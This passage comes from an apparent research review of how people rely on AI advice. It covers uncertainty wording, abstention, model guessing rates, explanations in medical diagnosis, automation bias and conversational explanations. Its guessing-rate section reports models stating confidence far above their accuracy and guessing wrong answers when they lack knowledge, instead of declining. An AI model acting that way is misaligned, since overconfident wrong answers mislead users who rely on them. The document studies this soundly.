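No form improved accuracy or widened the gap in agreement between right and wrong verdicts. The gap was narrower with a single percentage, but that could be due to chance. Shading the words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, by about the same amount for right and wrong verdicts.

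The model's overconfidence probably explains much of this. Villavicencio and colleagues kept answers in which the model was confident and wrong, because real systems produce them. Another problem is that the shading reflects each word's probability, which measures how predictable the word was, and a false statement can consist entirely of predictable words. Readers may have assumed that the unshaded passages were reliable.

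People who saw a percentage for each step also checked other sources less often than people who saw no uncertainty. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were less confident in their own answers too. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people judged the answer from its steps instead of looking elsewhere. If so, they relied on the model for both the answer and the estimate of how far to trust it.

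### Certainty and evidence in fact-checking

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a fact-checking experiment with 208 people who were not professional fact-checkers. Each saw eight claims with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. A third read neither explanation.

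In a pilot, people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI system. Warren and colleagues therefore asked participants whether to use the AI verdict or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true, and gave them five minutes for each claim. Their choice measures willingness to rely on the verdict, and someone who chose more research didn't necessarily think the verdict was wrong.

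| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |
| Neither | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, and some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. The stated certainty had more influence. People used 62.6% of verdicts when it was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. Warren and colleagues had made the stated certainty unrelated to whether the verdict was correct, so it could not help people spot the wrong verdicts.

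People nevertheless used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The documents are the most likely reason, since participants named them as a basis for their decision more often than any other source, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In the group with no explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making people noticeably better or worse at choosing which verdicts to use. The experiment used only eight claims, so part of the difference in how often people used right and wrong verdicts may reflect how hard particular claims were.

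Sun (2026) includes the same experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the thesis isn't separate confirmation.

### Words compared with percentages

Kim and colleagues expressed uncertainty in words and Villavicencio and colleagues used percentages, but their different results don't show that words work better. The uncertainty came from the experimenters in one study and from the model in the other, and the studies also had different participants and answers.

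People broadly agree on how to rank uncertainty phrases. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 expressions, and their typical answers rose steadily from the weakest expression to the strongest. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) identifies five phrases whose meanings in different studies overlap enough for a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

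The word "possible" covers a wide range of probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on how serious the outcome is. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when a doctor warned of deafness than when a doctor warned of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

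Small changes of wording can have large effects on behaviour. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
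| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so only large differences mean much. "I would answer" expresses no particular certainty, yet people relied on it as often as on "I'm fairly sure". An answer that expresses no doubt seems to convey confidence by default. The contrast between 4% and 96% is far larger than any difference Kim and colleagues found. Their participants could use the rest of the answer and its sources, as well as the opening words, to judge it.

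With percentages, people don't have to guess what a phrase means, and Ulmer and colleagues report that listeners tend to prefer numbers while speakers tend to prefer words. But a number can make an estimate look more precise than it is. People usually treat round figures such as 50% as approximate and 52% as exact. Some readers also find probabilities hard to interpret in any form.

A percentage can also measure something other than the chance that the verdict is right. One screen in the fact-checking experiment showed the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. Because there were only two possible verdicts, a reader could reasonably infer that the claim was 69% likely to be true. But the system had calculated certainty from entropy, which measures how evenly the model was split between the two verdicts, so a low figure meant only that the model was close to undecided. "Probably false, but the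 evidence is mixed" would have been less misleading, though also less precise.

### AI advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Recipients can also decline to give a conclusion. An official can ask for more documents, and a doctor can tell a patient that the diagnosis is still open. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline.

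Across five studies, 3,132 people were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that appear in little online text so that the AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong, and it almost always did. People in the AI groups could ask for its advice in the first four studies, while in the fifth, called Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

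Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
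| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether or not people had asked for the advice. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice also replaced some right answers with wrong ones. Study 2 also measured confidence. When accuracy wasn't paid for, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

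Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, they requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of them declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have a smaller effect on declining to answer when AI was available, but found no sign of this in any study.

Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the averages from Study 4, people with AI would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, and people without it would have lost about 4 cents.

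Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the results because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone who had found AI systems reliable in the past, and thought this answer was 75% likely to be right, would have been correct to give it under the payment rule. The participants misjudged the advice, and its form gave no sign that it might be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested advice that is usually right. They also didn't compare a confident wrong answer with a tentative one or with "I don't know."

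### When the AI system declines to answer

Researchers call it abstention when an AI system declines to give a verdict. A system that abstained only when it would have been wrong would remove the errors that people might accept without question. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested nearly that case with 259 clinicians, who made decisions about treating acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs can't supply the blood with enough oxygen. The system showed its wrong predictions to one group and withheld them from the other.

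Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when they worked alone, 55% of the time when the system withheld its wrong predictions, and even less often when they saw those predictions. Withholding the wrong predictions therefore prevented part of the drop in accuracy.

The remaining gap is puzzling, because clinicians saw no prediction either when they worked alone or when the system abstained. It could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals are wide (47% to 75% and 40% to 69%). But the type of error also changed. After an abstention, clinicians were more likely to fail to treat patients who needed it. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong. The increase appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI tools.

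Abstention can also affect how people treat the system's later verdicts. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. They chose first, then read the advice and could change their choice.

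The system gave one group advice on every decision but showed the other group "No advice available." on two of decisions three through six. According to the instructions, the system gave advice when its input would be beneficial, but the researchers had chosen at random which two decisions would get no advice. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

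| Self-rated financial skill | Switched after constant advice | Switched after two abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among less confident people could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. The effect averaged over everyone is close to zero, so reporting only the average would have hidden this difference. People's beliefs about their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy before seeing advice did not.

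For people who rated their own skill highly, the abstentions seem to have prevented a decline in acceptance of the system's advice. Among those whose first choice was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% when the system always gave advice. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance was 60.6% before the first abstention and 67.2% afterwards. People who rated their skill highly also reported less mental effort when the system sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues think this is why they stayed receptive, but in their analysis reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

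Instead of the two abstentions, the constant-advice group received two recommendations to switch to the other good option, even if they had already chosen well. The experiment therefore compares silence with advice that was often pointless. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between the number of such disagreements and later acceptance of advice, though the constant advice may still have been unusually tiresome. All the advice was correct, so the results don't show whether abstention would also make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

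A system can also withhold only the doubtful part of an answer. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, gave 148 people AI-written biographies in which human annotators had identified the false statements. Some people saw those statements highlighted, some saw the biographies without them, and others saw vaguer versions, such as "moving to another country in the 1950s" instead of "moving to Paris in 1950". Removing the statements or making them vague produced more trust than highlighting them, and people rated the answers about as highly as the highlighted ones.

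The extra trust was justified in this experiment because the errors were gone. An ordinary system would have to estimate which statements were false and would miss some. Readers would then trust the remaining errors more and would have no highlighted statement to look up. Like hedging in a radiology report, the vague version gives the reader less to check.

### How often current models guess

Stated doubt and declining to answer track a model's errors only if the model can distinguish questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Older models were overconfident in the calibration tests described earlier. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that models in a 2023 experiment stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

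A model's stated confidence can far exceed its accuracy when the questions are too hard for it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got 16% to 29% right on a hard multiple-choice exam. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probability the models computed internally for the answer, so that internal probability was a better measure of uncertainty than the stated confidence.

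Part of the cause is how developers test models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If the test subtracts a point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, as in the film experiment.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on 6,000 factual questions in six fields and penalises wrong guesses. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In the table, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

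| Model | Guessing rate when it doesn't know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The model that guesses on 59% of the other 40 gives about 24 wrong answers, more than a quarter of its 84 answers. The model that guesses on 4% of them gives about two wrong answers out of 62 and leaves 38 questions for the recipient to research.

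A low guessing rate alone doesn't make a model useful. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions. The highest accuracy was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1. The guessing rate also doesn't measure how sure the wrong answers sounded, and people have a better chance of catching a wrong guess that begins "I'm not sure" than one stated as fact.

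## Experiments on reasons, lists of options and timing

An AI system may state a wrong verdict with full confidence but give reasons that don't fit the case, and a recipient who notices the mismatch can reject the verdict. Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether this happens, and their results seem to conflict. In April, Spitzer and colleagues reported that radiologists made the most correct diagnoses when an AI system explained its reasoning step by step. In August, a study of skin disease reported that wrong AI predictions misled lay people more when they came with written explanations, and that primary care doctors gained most from a prediction with no explanation.

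### Radiologists with a short answer, a list or an explanation

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each from a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a menu. Twenty-four radiologists, chosen at random, worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three forms.

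In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver, and the diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The short answer was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The step-by-step explanation covered the blindness, the scans and the spread to other organs, and concluded that she had metastatic melanoma of the eye. The differential diagnosis listed metastatic carcinoma first, then four other conditions, none of them melanoma.

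Adherence appears as a range in the table where Spitzer and colleagues report it separately for right and wrong explanations.

| Form | Average length | AI's own accuracy | Follows right verdicts | Follows wrong verdicts | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 63 words | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Differential diagnosis | 209 words | 65% (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
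| Step-by-step explanation | 189 words | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only the step-by-step explanation clearly improved on working without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). The other two gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists judge whether the AI system is right, and that a list encourages automation bias.

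The adherence figures support the conclusion about the list better than the one about the explanation. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong verdicts, whether these came with a full explanation or as a short answer. The explanation was much better than the list at exposing errors, but no better than the short answer.

The explanation's lead over the short answer came mostly from cases in which the AI system was right. Radiologists followed a correct verdict in 73% to 75% of all cases with the explanation and 61% to 68% with the short answer. That difference is at least 5 points of the total 7.2-point lead. Part of it arose because GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it had to reason step by step.

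The radiologists also don't seem to have depended much on the steps in the explanation. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained an error, they followed 94% of the verdicts, compared with 91% when both were right. If they had been checking each step, the errors should have made some of them hesitate. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis without needing the explanation.

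Even the short answer sometimes repeated the findings from the case description that pointed to the diagnosis, as it did for the woman with melanoma. The experiment therefore comes closer to comparing long explanations with short ones than to comparing answers with and without reasons.

### Why the list did badly

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diagnoses looks complete. They cite research on fault trees, branching diagrams of the possible causes of a problem. People who study such a diagram tend to overlook causes it leaves out, and the effect may grow with the number of branches. A radiologist who was given the list in the melanoma case might never have thought of melanoma.

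This could explain why radiologists failed to look beyond the list, but not why they so often chose its first item. The ranking may have mattered more, since the list presented that item as the most likely. Spitzer and colleagues also say the list gave no explicit reasoning for each option. But their sample output has a sentence or two on every condition, so a lack of reasons can't be the whole explanation.

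Another possibility is that the wrong diagnoses in the list were harder to recognise. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in four cases with the step-by-step explanation and five with the short answer, and the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven. Because some wrong diagnoses are more convincing than others and each format had so few, the difference in adherence may partly reflect which cases GPT-4 got wrong.

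When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step explanation than with the list or the short answer. But the explanation had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every form. Radiologists were right in 94.0% of those cases with the explanation, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI.

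The check on equal cases weakens the main result less than it seems to. The published percentages imply that only eight of the 20 cases remained, and the scores are so high that GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all eight. These cases therefore show that a list doesn't hurt performance when the AI system is right, but not whether any form helps people catch errors. To compare the forms fairly on wrong verdicts, researchers would have to present the same wrong diagnosis of the same patient in all three forms.

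### Lay people and primary care doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on skin disease. In one, 623 people with no medical background each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the main comparison, they decided first, then saw the AI system's verdict and could change their answer. The AI system was right on ten of each person's photographs and wrong on two.

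Everyone saw a verdict, but its form varied by group. The first group saw only the prediction and a confidence figure. The second also saw a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction, and the third also saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth read an explanation by GPT-4V, an older language model that can interpret images. The table shows how many percentage points each form added to people's accuracy.

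| Form | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026 under the title *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The main figures did not change, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

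The four forms rank in the same order in every column. Forms that helped more when the AI system was right also harmed more when it was wrong. A form that helped people check the verdict would have combined a large gain with a small loss. None of the four did, so the difference between them was in how persuasive they were.

The written explanation still had the best overall result because the AI system was right five times out of six. In the table, the explanation scored 4.8 points higher than the bare prediction when the system was right and 6.5 points lower when it was wrong. It therefore improves on the bare prediction only if the system is right more than 6.5 ÷ (6.5 + 4.8), or about 58%, of the time. This estimate assumes that people would react in the same way to a less accurate system.

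Across all forms, AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. They would have done better by following every verdict, since the AI system was right 83.3% of the time.

Xu and colleagues give an example of a wrong explanation that misled people. The AI system classified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for that prediction, including that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma. Someone who looked at the photograph would probably have agreed that the mole was uneven, but they couldn't tell from this how often harmless moles are uneven too.

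In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without the patient's history. The computer suggested spellings from a list of 445 skin diseases. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone added 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation added 17.7, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

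Xu and colleagues also report that wrong verdicts barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and they take this as a sign of resilience. Accuracy is a weak measure of resilience here, because it doesn't fall when a doctor replaces one wrong answer with another from the AI system, and the doctors' accuracy was only 11.5% to begin with. Counting how often they switched to the wrong verdict would be a better test.

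The explanations did help the doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. For lay people, written explanations made the match worse when the AI system was wrong.

The results for the two groups of doctors conflict less than they seem to. Spitzer and colleagues estimate that the step-by-step explanation added between 0.3 and 14.2 points compared with the short answer. In Xu and colleagues' study, the 95% confidence interval for the written explanation compared with the bare prediction runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. A gain of two or three points from an explanation would fit both results. The clearer conflict is between the radiologists, who followed no more wrong verdicts when they had a full explanation, and the lay people, who followed more.

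### What expertise protects against

Xu, the study's lead author, thinks that clinicians and lay people use explanations for different purposes. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI system against it, whereas a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

The lay people and the doctors had different tasks, so comparing them directly can't test this idea. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied more on the AI system than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

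Explanations seem to help specialists somewhat in their own field. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations. The effect varied widely, as 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Experience only partly protects people against a wrong verdict, even one without a persuasive argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on a standard scale, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

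| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A bare category reduced these radiologists' accuracy far more than a written explanation reduced that of the lay people in the skin experiment, so removing the reasons does not protect against error. The run of ten correct suggestions may have made the radiologists less careful, and mammogram readers often have to choose between neighbouring categories that have no clear boundary.

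In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from AI systems helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. Biased answers greatly reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it.

### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

Training doctors to use AI is an obvious remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers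 had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

Independent physicians graded the answers without knowing which recommendations each doctor had received. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points overall and 18.3 for the final diagnosis alone.

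These averages cover all six patients, but only three of the recommendations contained errors. If the other three patients' scores were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each patient they concerned, and final-diagnosis scores by about 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

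The trial doesn't show that doctors defer to AI systems more than to people. No group received the same errors presented as another doctor's opinion, so a colleague's bad advice might have been just as harmful. The trial also had no group without advice, so we can't tell whether the doctors who received flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone.

That reply limits what the trial shows about AI specifically, but the doctors still accepted errors that their training should have helped them find. A widely used AI system can also repeat the same mistake in many places, while a colleague's mistake usually affects one patient or hospital.

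### Reasons that the recipient can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only by making a verdict easier to verify. This could account for the results of both lay people and experts. They support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They define success strictly, requiring the person and the AI system together to outperform either one alone.

In 24 of the comparisons, Fok and Weld judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Tasks in this group included predicting whether defendants would reoffend and spotting fake reviews, and the explanation usually showed which details had influenced the system most. The human-AI pair failed the test in 21 of these comparisons. It passed in the other three, but people did just as well with only the verdict and a confidence score. In the remaining five comparisons, the explanation did allow verification,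 and the pair passed every time. Those tasks were mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles and two multiple-choice tests with interactive explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They classed written reasons for answers to logic problems as unverifiable, which looks doubtful given newer evidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested such reasons on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with an AI system that was right 60% of the time.

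| What people saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probability | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| Prediction and a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI system's correct predictions and correctly answered 47.5% of the questions that the system got wrong. Both figures were the highest of any group, so on this task explanations helped people accept right answers and catch wrong ones. A logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, and a careful reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Whether people can verify an answer seems to depend on both the quality of the explanation and the type of task.

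Lay people shown a photograph of a mole could confirm that the mole was uneven, but the diagnosis also depended on medical knowledge that was in neither the photograph nor the explanation. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows many masses in the liver can look for them and also knows which diseases cause them. A lay person may therefore have to take on trust a reason that a radiologist can check.

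When people can't check the reasons, they seem to judge an explanation by how it looks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured 57 features of AI explanations in a question-answering task and tested how well each one predicted whether the AI system's answer was right and whether people chose that explanation. A language model's rating of how well the explanation reflected an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, and its rating of how coherent the reasoning was did so 72% of the time. People's choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or shared words with the question (63%).

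In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the researchers deliberately gave people no way to check a model's answers. The model's reasoning and explanations written afterwards both made people more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. Only a pair of arguments, one for the model's answer and one against it, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Fok and Weld's variation on the maze suggests why opposing arguments might work. The maze has three exits, and a person uses an AI system to find the nearest one. If the system draws only the path to the exit it picks, the person can't tell whether another exit is nearer, so it needs to draw the shortest path to each exit for the person to compare them. A doctor choosing between diagnoses also has to compare them, and an argument for one diagnosis can be accurate in every detail without showing that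 it is more likely than the others.

A differential diagnosis covers several possibilities, so by this argument it should be a good form. But the reasons in GPT-4's list mostly supported its ranking. In the melanoma case, the sentences on the lower items explained why each was less likely than the first. Spitzer and colleagues didn't test an unordered list with the best evidence for each diagnosis, which would be closer to the maze with three paths.

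### How explanations change what people look at

Even when a recipient could check the reasons, doing so takes time. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites research showing that people verify an AI system's answer only when the effort is low enough. A simple model shows how an explanation could reduce checking as well as encourage it. Let *e* be the chance that the verdict is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong verdict. Checking is worth its cost *c* if

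*c* < *e* × *d* × *L*

Suppose a verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, a check would catch half of all errors, and an error wastes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes. A good explanation reduces the time a check takes (*c*) by showing the recipient where to look, or increases the chance of catching an error (*d*) by making errors easier to see. But a persuasive explanation also lowers the recipient's estimate of the chance of error (*e*). If that estimate falls to 5%, a check seems worthwhile only if it takes less than 90 seconds, even if the verdict is no more reliable.

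An eye-tracking experiment with hospital staff fits this account. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommends changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when too many people are on duty. Of the 16 participants, 12 were ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts, and four were nurses. Each participant accepted or declined 12 recommendations, six of which included a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

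| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the recommendations (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Recommendations accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of seven (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The reasons drew people's attention to the recommendations and away from the shift plan, where they could have checked whether the ward really had too many staff. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that people felt less need to check the plan themselves. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people also read the source documents less when they were given explanations.

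The reasons didn't make people accept more recommendations, and looking less at the plan isn't necessarily a mistake. If "reduction of overstaffing" showed a manager which number to look at, a glance may have been enough. To find out, the researchers would have had to include bad recommendations and count how many people accepted them. Part of the shift in attention is unavoidable because reasons add text that people need time to read.

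Another form in the same study confused people. The software forecast how much care patients would need and drew a shaded band around the forecast. The band was wider when the forecast was less certain. A note on how to read the band was available, but people often failed to identify the days when the forecast was most and least certain. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 3.94 out of 7 with the band and 5.00 without it.

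### Seeing the verdict before or after deciding

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the verdict. In the human-first order, people made a decision, then saw the verdict and decided again. In the AI-first order, they saw the verdict with the photograph from the start, made a decision, and then decided again after the verdict disappeared.

The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. The estimated gaps were half a point among lay people and two points among doctors, and both could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues still recommend the human-first order because AI-first seemed to make people more deferential. They call people deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI system was right. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average in the AI-first order, but this difference was not significant after adjustment. Among doctors who read written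 explanations, the share was 19 points higher. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this increase as the weak point in the doctors' resistance to error.

The evidence for that is weak. The 153 doctors were divided among four forms and two orders, with about 19 in each combination, so an increase of 19 percentage points is about four people. The measure also counts some independent doctors as deferential. If a doctor has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any one photograph correctly without help, the chance of missing two is 0.885 × 0.885, or 78%. Most doctors who ignored the AI system would therefore have missed both photographs on which it was wrong, as a deferential doctor would. This problem affects both orders, so the increase may be real, but its size is hard to interpret.

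Research on shopping supports the idea that an AI opinion has more influence when it comes first. *First Impressions* (2026) showed people an AI summary of a product either before or after reviews by other customers. The summary changed people's ratings more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. People who read the reviews first may have had something to compare the summary with.

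Some medical evidence favours the opposite order. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy significantly if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all if they came after. Both findings could be true if an early verdict has more influence, because it would then help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong, as written explanations did for lay people. The better order would depend on how often the AI system is right compared with the person, which may be why the two orders produced the same final accuracy in the skin experiments.

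Another advantage of a human-first order, which accuracy doesn't measure, is that it records what the recipient thought before seeing the verdict. A hospital can then count how often the AI system led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one. But this order takes longer, and a doctor in a hurry may enter a token first opinion to get to the verdict.

Zewe describes a compromise in which the software asks for the user's hypothesis and then suggests other conditions to consider. Xu and colleagues haven't tested this design. It would probably suit doctors better than lay people, because the user needs a hypothesis worth stating. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. The definition of "deferential" exaggerates that gap, because it selects people who ended up with wrong answers on two particular photographs. But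 people who know little about skin disease have a weaker first opinion to defend, whichever order they follow.

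## Experiments on dialogue, critique and questions

A recipient who doubts a fixed explanation can only accept it or set it aside. In a conversation, the recipient can ask why a finding matters, supply a fact the AI system lacked, or propose another conclusion. This should make wrong verdicts easier to catch. But a system that can answer questions can also defend its mistakes or abandon a correct answer because someone objected.

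### Conversation compared with a fixed explanation

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju had 306 people decide on ten loan applications. They decided first, saw the verdict of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision. One group saw only the verdict, another could also open a dashboard of explanations, and the rest got explanations from a chatbot. One version of the chatbot also compared the person's criteria with the system's. Another ran on a language model and could take any question.

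| Form | Switched to a right verdict after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against a wrong verdict | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot that compared criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
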